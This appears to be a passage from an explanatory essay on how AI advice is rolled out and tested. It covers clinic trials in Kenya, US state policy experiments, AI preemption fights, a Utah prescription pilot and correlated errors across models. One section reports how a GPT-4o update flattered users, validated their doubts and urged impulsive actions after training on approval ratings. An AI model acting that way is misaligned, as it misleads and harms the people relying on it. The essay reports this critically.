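Penda Health went through most of the steps in order. In February 2024 it introduced the first version of AI Consult, which gave advice when clinicians asked for it. Penda's quality team scored 100 randomly selected cases and found no unsafe advice. But clinicians used it in only about 60 per cent of visits, so Penda rebuilt it to check every visit automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and ran it for the others without showing them its output.

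The study covered about 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Korom and colleagues found that, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

In the first month, the reductions had been 6 and 4 per cent, which could have been due to chance. At first, clinicians who could see the tool's red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as clinicians who couldn't, in 35 to 40 per cent of visits. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the clinicians and told them how they compared with colleagues, and the share fell to 20 per cent. A rule to stop after a month without clear benefit would have ended the rollout just before the results improved.

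The effect on patients is less clear. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in four (p = 0.234). Only about four patients in ten answered the call.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the reduction in errors. The physicians rated visits using only the clinicians' notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians.

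A second trial began in the same network on 22 April 2025, four days after this rollout ended, with an almost identical tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. This time the main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of those whose clinicians did not.

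The raw figures slightly favour the clinicians without the tool, but the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The tool may help patients a little, but the trial didn't establish that it does. However, experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better in the AI group.

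Both studies found better decisions on paper and no proven benefit to patients. One reason is that treatment rarely failed in either group. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in even rarer events, such as hospital admissions and deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients. The stakeholders decided not to extend the trial. The researchers also warn that it was too small to rule out rare harms.

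The comparison group was also hard to keep separate. Clinicians from both groups treated 306 of the patients, and a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some clinicians who should not have had it. The researchers excluded the shared patients, but colleagues in the same clinic could still learn from one another. This kind of mixing makes the groups more alike and can hide a real effect.

The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for their time, since newer models are likely to perform better. But a clinic that switches to a newer model no longer has trial evidence for the advice it is using, while one that keeps the old version misses any improvements. Clinics that want both the evidence and the improvements need to repeat at least a short comparison with each new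 version.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had done well with a small group of users, then withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

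OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Automated tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding, along with chat quality and personality. Safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. Experts tried the model by hand. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one. It compared the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred, and how they used the product.

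None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but the automated results looked good and the trial users seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI now says this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test had a comparison group, but it measured approval, and people can approve of advice that is bad for them. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional signal in training the update, so it was judging the model partly by the kind of feedback that had shaped it. Flattery earns approval in both training and testing. Asking farmers after one harvest whether they like the new schedule would have a similar weakness.

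In its first statement, which Simon Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI went from a small test to the full release with no stage in between, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Going back was quick because OpenAI still had the old model, but it couldn't undo anything people had already done on the new one's advice. OpenAI has since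 said that it will test for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a release, and sometimes add an opt-in trial phase.

### The limited release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "over the coming days". In companies with an enterprise subscription, the model stays off until an administrator turns it on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a slower schedule for the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, which go first to a small group of testers and then out through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

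OpenAI released Astra in phases mainly to prevent misuse. It had concluded that the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them with little human guidance. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got the model first so that they could address vulnerabilities. A head start for defenders is useful even if nobody measures anything, and early users may report faults before millions of others encounter them.

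But this kind of staging can't show how good the model's advice is. OpenAI didn't choose the first organisations at random, so if they do better than others, it may be because they were better run to begin with. The launch announcement sets no result the first group must achieve before the next one gets access. And a few days is too short a time to judge most advice by its consequences, even with a suitable comparison group.

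Customers could run that comparison themselves. OpenAI's controls let organisations start with a limited configuration and expand it later. A company with 40 similar offices could turn Astra on in 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' results after a year.

### One schedule at the end

A staged rollout gives early feedback and limits how many people a bad recommendation can reach, but it doesn't create variety. If all five waves go well, the 50 districts still end up with the same schedule, and any fault not found during the rollout is then in every field.

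The organisers could stage several schedules at once, but each would get fewer districts. If the first wave tried two new schedules in five districts each, the standard error of the difference between them would be 9.5 units after one season, compared with 5.3 if ten districts tried one new schedule and 40 stayed on the old ones. With so few districts, the organisers would be strongly tempted to test only one new schedule and give it to everyone. The districts could instead stop after the third wave and leave 20 on their old schedules as a comparison group, but those 20 would have smaller harvests if the new schedule is better.

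## Do federations learn from local experiments?

A federation might avoid ending up with a single schedule, because each state decides for itself and states can try several schedules at once without anyone planning it. US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis expressed this hope in 1932, when he dissented from a decision striking down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. He wrote that "a single courageous State" could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

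Brandeis overestimated how readily a state would go first and how readily the others would notice the result and act on it.

### Who goes first?

Districts have a reason to let their neighbours run trials and then copy the results, which economists call free-riding. Suppose a new schedule has an even chance of adding 10 units to a district's harvest, and testing it takes 3 units' worth of labour and seed. A district on its own would try it, because the expected gain is 5 units. But if a neighbour is already trying a different schedule with the same odds, the district does better to wait and copy. Its own trial would help it only if that trial succeeded and the neighbour's failed, which happens one time in four, so its expected gain is only 2.5 units. The second trial therefore doesn't happen, even though the two districts' combined expected gain of 5 units would exceed the 3 units needed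 to run it.

Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, asked how free-riding affects what districts choose to try, as well as how often they try anything. Their model has two districts whose ideal policies lie a distance h apart on a line. Each district picks a policy, decides whether to pay for a trial of it, and sees both results. It then keeps its own policy or switches to the other's. Its payoff is

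success − c(d) − k

Success is 1 if the district's final policy has been shown to work and 0 if not. The distance from that policy to the district's ideal is d, and c(d) is the district's loss from that distance. Running a trial costs the district k.

If a trial works with probability p, a district will want to switch with probability p(1 − p), when its own trial fails and its neighbour's works. The two districts would therefore do best if each shifted its trial some way towards the other's ideal, so that a success would be useful to both. If c(d) = d² and the districts are not too different, the best shift is p(1 − p) × h, which is a quarter of the distance between them when p is one half.

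Callander and Harstad find that districts left to themselves choose policies their neighbours would dislike copying, even when other policies would suit them better, because this gives the neighbours a reason to run their own trials. District 12 might, for example, build its trial around an expensive pump that no other district owns. The more alike districts are, the further apart their policies move, because similar neighbours are the most tempted to copy. Districts that differ somewhat can therefore learn more from each other than near-identical ones.

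Callander and Harstad then add what they call a "clumsy" central government, which can only impose one policy on both districts. Once the trials are over, imposing it does harm, since one district may lose a policy that suited it better. But beforehand, each district wants its own policy to become the common one, so it has more reason to run a trial and to pick a policy the other would accept. This "policy tournament" works only if the centre waits for the results. Andrews (2015) reports Callander's main recent example, the Massachusetts health reform under Governor Mitt Romney, elements of which Congress later built into the Affordable Care Act. The model requires an advance agreement to follow the winner, however, and no state had made one.

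In the model, everyone can also see whether a trial has worked. On farms, a tournament could easily reward luck. Suppose each of 50 districts tries a different schedule. The schedules' true effects have a standard deviation of about 3 units, and local luck in each season's harvest has a standard deviation of 15. After one season, the winning district would typically be about 34 units above the average, but its schedule would account for only 1.3 of them. If the centre waited eight seasons and compared averages, the winner would be about 14 units above the average, with 3.3 of them due to its schedule.

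### What voters reward

Countries that aren't federations can run local trials too. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) gives examples from highly centralised governments. In the 1970s the Soviet leadership let Georgia try Hungarian-style farm management, then extended it to other areas. According to a 2003 survey, Britain had run well over 100 pilot schemes in five years, and the government might run out of untouched places to test policies.

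Cai and Treisman compared the incentives of local and national politicians, using a model with three districts. A local candidate has to win his own district, whose voters gain nothing when other districts learn from them, so he offers too few experiments. A national candidate needs only two of the three districts and can put a risky trial in the third. Suppose a trial has a one in ten chance of working, and the district gains 10 units if it succeeds and loses 20 if it fails. The trial district loses 17 units on average in the first year. Each of the other two gains one unit on average the year after, by copying the trial if it succeeded. The country as a whole loses on average, but a national candidate can win the other two districts by promising the trial.

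With many districts, this logic pushes a national government towards experimenting in about half of them. That is also the best split for measuring an effect, but here votes determine which half gets the trial. Choosing the districts by lottery would keep the two halves comparable and stop a government from placing all the risk on its opponents.

Local governments have another weakness that AI advice could make worse. Cai and Treisman find that when one experiment looks more promising than the rest, uncoordinated districts all choose it, while a central government spreads its trials over several. If 50 independent districts ask the same AI for the most promising schedule, they will probably all get the same answer, and the federation would then test only one schedule.

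Both studies are theoretical. They explain why local freedom alone may produce few useful trials, but neither counts the experiments that real governments run, so they can't show how large the shortfall is.

### What states copy

The evidence is better on how policies spread after somebody has tried them. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) traced 602 policies, on topics from education and guns to voting and taxes, through 48 states from the 1950s to the 2010s. They wanted to know what the next states to adopt a policy had in common with those that already had it.

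Between 1950 and 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had it. Since 2000, the best predictor by far has been whether states controlled by the same party have it. States also adopt new policies faster than before. Party control remained almost as strong a predictor when DellaVigna and Kim accounted for voters' opinions and migration between states.

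The spread of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, shows the change. When the programme began in 1966, 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four, and a state's politics didn't predict when it joined. The Affordable Care Act later offered to extend Medicaid to more adults, with the federal government paying the full cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 per cent afterwards. This time, a state's Republican vote share predicted very accurately when it would adopt the extension. Republican states tended to adopt it later, even though a larger share of their people stood to benefit.

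None of this directly measures whether states copy what works. DellaVigna and Kim could not observe how effective most of the policies were. They sorted some of the policies that economists had evaluated into effective and ineffective ones, and party had become more important in the spread of both. The earlier pattern doesn't prove that states learned from each other either, since neighbouring states have similar economies and compete with each other, and either could lead them to pass similar laws.

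States can still learn from results in some fields. Callander and Harstad cite research by Craig Volden (2006) that found successful policies spread between similar states. DellaVigna and Kim found that state vaccination laws passed since 1980 did not follow party lines, although laws about COVID-19 did. An irrigation schedule might spread on its merits as long as neither party adopts it as a cause.

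### The best counties in China

China has tried to organise this kind of learning from the centre. The government often tests a policy at a few "experimentation points", sometimes in several rounds, before deciding whether to adopt it nationwide. It then spreads what worked, "from point to surface". The Communist Party began working this way in the 1940s, when it lacked the capacity to carry out land reform everywhere at once.

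Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020, including trials of carbon trading and insurance against farming disasters. More than 80 per cent took place in economically better-off areas. The agency overseeing many of them had asked for representative sites, but local politicians hoping for promotion were keen to take part, and ministers favoured places where they had political ties. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to such incentives.

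Local governments also spent almost 5 per cent more on the policy area under trial during the experiment, but did not repeat the increase when the policy went national. The trial had therefore tested the policy with extra money and attention that the national rollout lacked.

The central government could have corrected for both problems, the favourable sites and the extra effort that doesn't last, when it read the results. Wang and Yang find that it did so only in part. Policies tested in better-off places were more likely to become national. So were policies whose test sites received an unrelated windfall from land sales during the trial. After the national rollout, places resembling the test sites benefited substantially more than others. Wang and Yang (2025) published the study in the *Journal of Political Economy* with the same conclusions, describing the centre as "not fully sophisticated"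 in reading the results.

The same problem could arise on a smaller scale in the 50 districts. Suppose the new schedule adds 6 units in each of the ten districts with the best canals and subtracts one unit in each of the other 40. The average gain is 0.4 units, but a trial in only the ten best districts would show a gain of 6. Drawing lots among the farms inside those districts would not help, because every farm there has a good canal. The economist Hunt Allcott found this bias in 2015 in randomised trials of Opower's energy-saving programmes in the United States. Results from the first ten sites greatly overstated how well the programme would work in the next 101.

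Wang and Yang note that studies of American states, and of some development experiments, found much less bias towards favourable sites. DellaVigna and Kim found that states with more resources were no more likely to introduce new policies. Central direction let China run trials on a scale few federations could match, but the career rewards that made officials eager to run them also made the results less reliable.

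### Trials that others can use

A lottery among all 50 districts would also prevent most of the bias towards favourable sites. If the law or local resistance rules that out, the organisers can draw lots among volunteers, but they would then learn only how the schedule affects districts that want it.

Trial districts should also work with their ordinary budgets and staff. It is reasonable to compensate them for a bad harvest, if the money arrives afterwards and doesn't pay for better ditches during the trial. Sharing the cost of trials would also reduce free-riding. If a trial costs 3 units and all 50 districts contribute equally, each pays 0.06.

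In China, the government rarely cancels a failed experiment openly. Most failed experiments just stop spreading, so other places can't tell a policy that failed from one that nobody tried to extend. Silence about failures also makes chance successes look convincing. A useless schedule has about a 2 per cent chance of looking clearly better than the old ones in a single trial. If 20 states each test it and publish only successes, there is about a 37 per cent chance that at least one will have an apparent success to publish. Registering every trial before planting would let readers count the failures.

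Small states also need to pool their results. Suppose five states have ten districts each, and every state puts five of its districts on the new schedule. With the same random variation in harvests as before, a single state would need about 40 seasons before a true gain of 3 units reached twice the standard error, while the five states together would need about eight. To pool their results, the states have to test the same version of the advice and measure the harvest the same way, which takes more coordination than Brandeis's phrase suggests.

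### Rules for AI and permission to follow it

A state can experiment with rules for AI, for instance by requiring companies to publish safety plans. It can also experiment with AI advice itself, by letting an AI do something the law reserves for professionals. The political fight in the United States is mostly about the rules, and in particular about preemption, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

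In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing almost any state or local law that regulated AI. Its supporters later offered to shorten it to five years and tie it to federal broadband money (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*). On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Critics objected, among other things, that no federal rules would have replaced the state ones.

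President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that a president or agency cannot cancel state law without one.

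The administration can still discourage states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader opposing a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate.

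The courts have settled little so far. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images from ordinary photographs, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A judge refused in September to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed, but its case rests on free speech, so it may not settle how far federal law can displace state rules.

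Proposals in Congress have become narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from adding duties on those developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still regulate the people and organisations that use AI.

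After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed replacing this with "floor preemption", under which states could be stricter than the federal law but not more lenient. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the change. On 1 December, Fiefia debated preemption in Washington with Alan Butler, EPIC's director, and Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia and Butler did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and that Schruers questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

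### Who should write the rules?

The case for a single national rule is strongest for the development of large models. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, point out that companies build one model at great cost and sell it everywhere, so conflicting demands on how they build it are wasteful. The federal government also has more of the expertise to judge national security risks. Schruers told the Washington panel that states already make contradictory demands, for example by requiring websites to check users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do so. He added that such conflicts would be hardest on small companies. His trade group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends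 on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

One state can also end up setting rules for the others. If California, with its large market, sets strict requirements, a developer may find it cheapest to change its model for everybody. People in the other 49 states then live under a rule they had no vote on, so the experiment is no longer, in Brandeis's words, "without risk to the rest of the country." It also fails as an experiment, because no state without the rule is left for comparison.

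Companies don't always give in like this. California set the first limits on car emissions in the 1960s, and when other states began to consider their own, the industry asked for a national standard. Congress overrode the states in 1967 but let California seek permission to keep its own rules, so the country had two standards. A small state can prompt a federal law too. Less than a month after Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect, Congress replaced it with a much weaker federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress can act quickly once an outlier causes real trouble. They saw no such outlier in AI in September 2025, when only Colorado had passed a sweeping law.

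Those who want to let states regulate AI argue that nobody yet knows which rules it needs. Bullock compares the 2025 moratorium to banning states from regulating electricity in its first years, which would have left federal officials licensing electricians. He wants Congress to preempt narrow kinds of state law one at a time, after deciding what federal rule should replace each. He accepts that early state rules can become entrenched before anyone knows whether they are good. Fiefia objects even to a temporary freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September for federal AI rules that would leave state laws in force.

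Bullock's sequence resembles the tournament in Callander and Harstad's model, in which the centre harmonises only after the trials. But this works only if the trials produce results, and state AI laws may not. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024, postponed it to 30 June 2026, and replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before it took effect. Nobody found out whether the original would have reduced discrimination or driven companies away. If other states now avoid similar laws, they will be responding to Colorado's political difficulties rather than to evidence about the law's effects. A state that wants others to learn from its law should decide what to measure before the law takes effect, and identify a state without such a law for comparison.

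Floor preemption would let states test whether rules stricter than the federal minimum make AI safer, but not whether the minimum itself is stricter than it needs to be. Congress could allow the second kind of test by letting states apply for temporary exemptions, on the condition that they publish the results.

For the 50 districts, the scope of any federal law matters more than its strictness. The 2025 moratorium might have stopped a state from requiring farms to adopt AI schedules in stages, since that requirement would regulate the use of an AI system. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably allow it. Treating rules on using AI differently from rules on training it is sensible, because a rule about how farms in one valley use advice burdens other states less than a rule about how a company trains its model.

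### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is experimenting with AI advice through a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that temporarily relaxes certain rules so that companies can test a technology while officials watch. Under it, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

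According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the AI handles renewals in that class on its own and refers uncertain cases to a doctor. The rollout is staged by type of drug, and a failure in one class need not affect the others.

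After five months the state published some results, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab test, before deciding on the other 9 per cent, or about one in 15 of all cases. They also considered 31 per cent of the referrals overcautious.

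These figures measure how often the AI and the doctors agreed, not whether patients did well. Doctors may approve a renewal that later harms someone, or ask for a test that turns out to be unnecessary. And 250 reviews per class are too few to reveal rare dangers. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 100, there would be about an 8 per cent chance of seeing none in 250. At one in 1,000, the chance would be about 78 per cent. The review stage can therefore catch a bad system, but passing it doesn't establish that a system is safe enough to run alone.

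Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state's AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation and that the system could not start new prescriptions or change treatments. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to a tool after approval without the same scrutiny. The earlier evidence would then apply to an older version of the tool, as with the clinics in Nairobi.

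ConsumerAffairs' *Utah makes history* reports that Utah will also track delays, patient satisfaction and avoidable emergency visits, and publish the data. The figures on emergency visits will mean little without a comparison group, which the state could create by asking a randomly chosen half of applicants to wait six months.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires member states to set up sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under supervision for a limited time before selling them. The supervising authority then writes a report on the results and lessons. However, the public can see the report only if both the company and the authority agree, so failures could go unpublished, as they do in China. The sandboxes are also meant mainly to help companies develop products that comply with the law, and a system can comply fully but still give advice that doesn't improve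 on what people did before.

Doctronic has been talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, so Utah's pilot could become an experiment across several states. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 patients normally need emergency care because of their medicines within six months, and AI renewal raises this to 15. A trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. One state might struggle to enrol that many, but four states could combine their patients if they used the same version of the system and counted emergency visits in the same way. If the other three instead adopt the pilot just because doctors in Utah agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals, officials will still not know how AI renewal affects patients.

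## Are several AI models several independent advisers?

Four states that pool their results on one AI system learn a lot about that system but nothing about its rivals. The 50 districts could instead consult five AI models from five companies. If the models recommend different schedules, the districts can try several, and the better ones can spread. Using several models might also limit the harm from one model's mistake to the districts that follow that model.

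Both benefits depend on how different the models are. If five models recommend the same dates, the districts get only one variant, and a shared mistake such as overlooking salt will ruin every field at once. Mistakes that different advisers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and the more common they are, the less a second or fifth opinion is worth.

### The effective number of advisers

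Suppose n models each estimate the best sowing date, and each typically misses it by 10 days (one standard deviation, σ). If their errors are independent, the average of the n estimates has a variance of σ²/n, because guesses that are too early partly cancel guesses that are too late. Errors that the models share don't cancel. If ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors, the variance of the average is

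σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of advisers, which is how many fully independent advisers would be as informative as the n similar ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five models with ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent advisers. Their average misses the best date by about 8.2 days, compared with 4.5 days for five independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent advisers cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 1.7 here.

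| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| No limit | no limit | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people in one village, whose answers tend to be alike. The formula assumes that all the advisers are equally accurate and every pair is equally similar, so it is only a rough guide for real models.

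### The argument from hiring

Algorithmic monoculture, named after the farming practice of growing a single crop, is when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. People had long warned that a shared algorithm could fail everywhere at once if conditions changed. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even under normal conditions.

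In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm instead uses its own evaluator, who ranks the candidates independently, it usually gets the evaluator's first choice, which can be better.

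Two firms can each make a sensible choice to adopt the same algorithm and both end up slightly worse off. Suppose they are hiring from three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. In a standard model of noisy rankings (the Mallows model), a firm that relies on its own evaluator gets a hire worth 1.241 on average if the other firm does the same. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 1.277. Once the other firm switches too, both average 1.236, and neither would gain by going back, because its average would fall to 1.229.

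The loss in this example is only about half a per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

The result also depends on the firms competing for the same people. Fifty districts can all adopt the same schedule without using it up, so the hiring argument applies to them only where they compete for something scarce. For instance, the canal may run dry if they all follow one model's recommendation to open their sluices in the same week. For the districts, the older worry that everyone could fail together matters more, as does having no different schedules to compare.

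### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used data from two leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and on one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models had answered 12,032. For each pair of models, they counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

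On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random picks would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong on the same question, so they are not values of ρ. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so even independent advisers who are both wrong would agree more often than if they picked wrong answers at random.

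A test on job applications comes closer to measuring ρ. Kim and colleagues asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, rated 450 of the pairs by hand, and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. At that value, five models are worth about 1.4 independent advisers. The true number of advisers may be higher, because the human ratings also contain mistakes, and each one counts as an error shared by all the models.

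More accurate models also made more similar errors. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, Kim and colleagues' regression implies a correlation of about 0.74 between their errors on the résumés, and about 74 per cent matching wrong answers on Helm.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. They started from error consistency, an existing measure that counts the questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and then corrects for chance:

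(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time are both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If two models this accurate are actually both right or both wrong on 91 per cent, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For two equally accurate models, error consistency equals the correlation between their mistakes, so it can serve as ρ in the formula.

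Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for how confident each model is in each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so little of this trend seems to come from good models failing only on the hardest questions, where every model fails.

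Much more capable models have since replaced the ones in these two studies. If the link between accuracy and similarity has held, the advice a district gets from the best current models is less independent than these figures suggest.

### Similar answers to open questions

Several quite different planting schedules may work, whereas a multiple-choice question usually has one right answer. Zhong and colleagues modelled how one AI system can reduce variety among its users, and several systems could do the same if they tend to make the same suggestions.

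Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. They gave 25 models 100 such requests, including "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored the similarity of the answers with software that turns texts into numbers and gives texts of similar meaning a score near 1. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, and two models from the same company once produced an identical motto for a self-help page. The answers about time seemed to form two groups, a larger one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

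The scores are high compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be fairly similar, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that pairs of answers with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still score 0.70 to 0.72. Some convergence remains after allowing for this, since pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did.

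Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request about time with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. About 80 per cent of the 750 answers used the river. The next most common images were a sculptor (18 per cent), a pickpocket (16 per cent) and a weaver (14 per cent), and there were many rarer ones. Some answers offered several images. Neither study compared the models with people, who also often describe time as a river. If schedules followed the same pattern, about four districts in five would get the same basic advice whichever of these companies' models they asked.

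Changing the prompt helps to some extent. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to avoid the metaphor that most language models would produce, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. But they could classify fewer answers, and the number of different ideas didn't rise by more than chance could explain.

### Different methods, the same estimate

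In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found much more variety in how AI systems carry out research. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, two coding agents that write and run their own programs. Each agent made 20 attempts, with no memory of earlier ones, to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier study, 73 human research teams had answered the same question with the same survey data.

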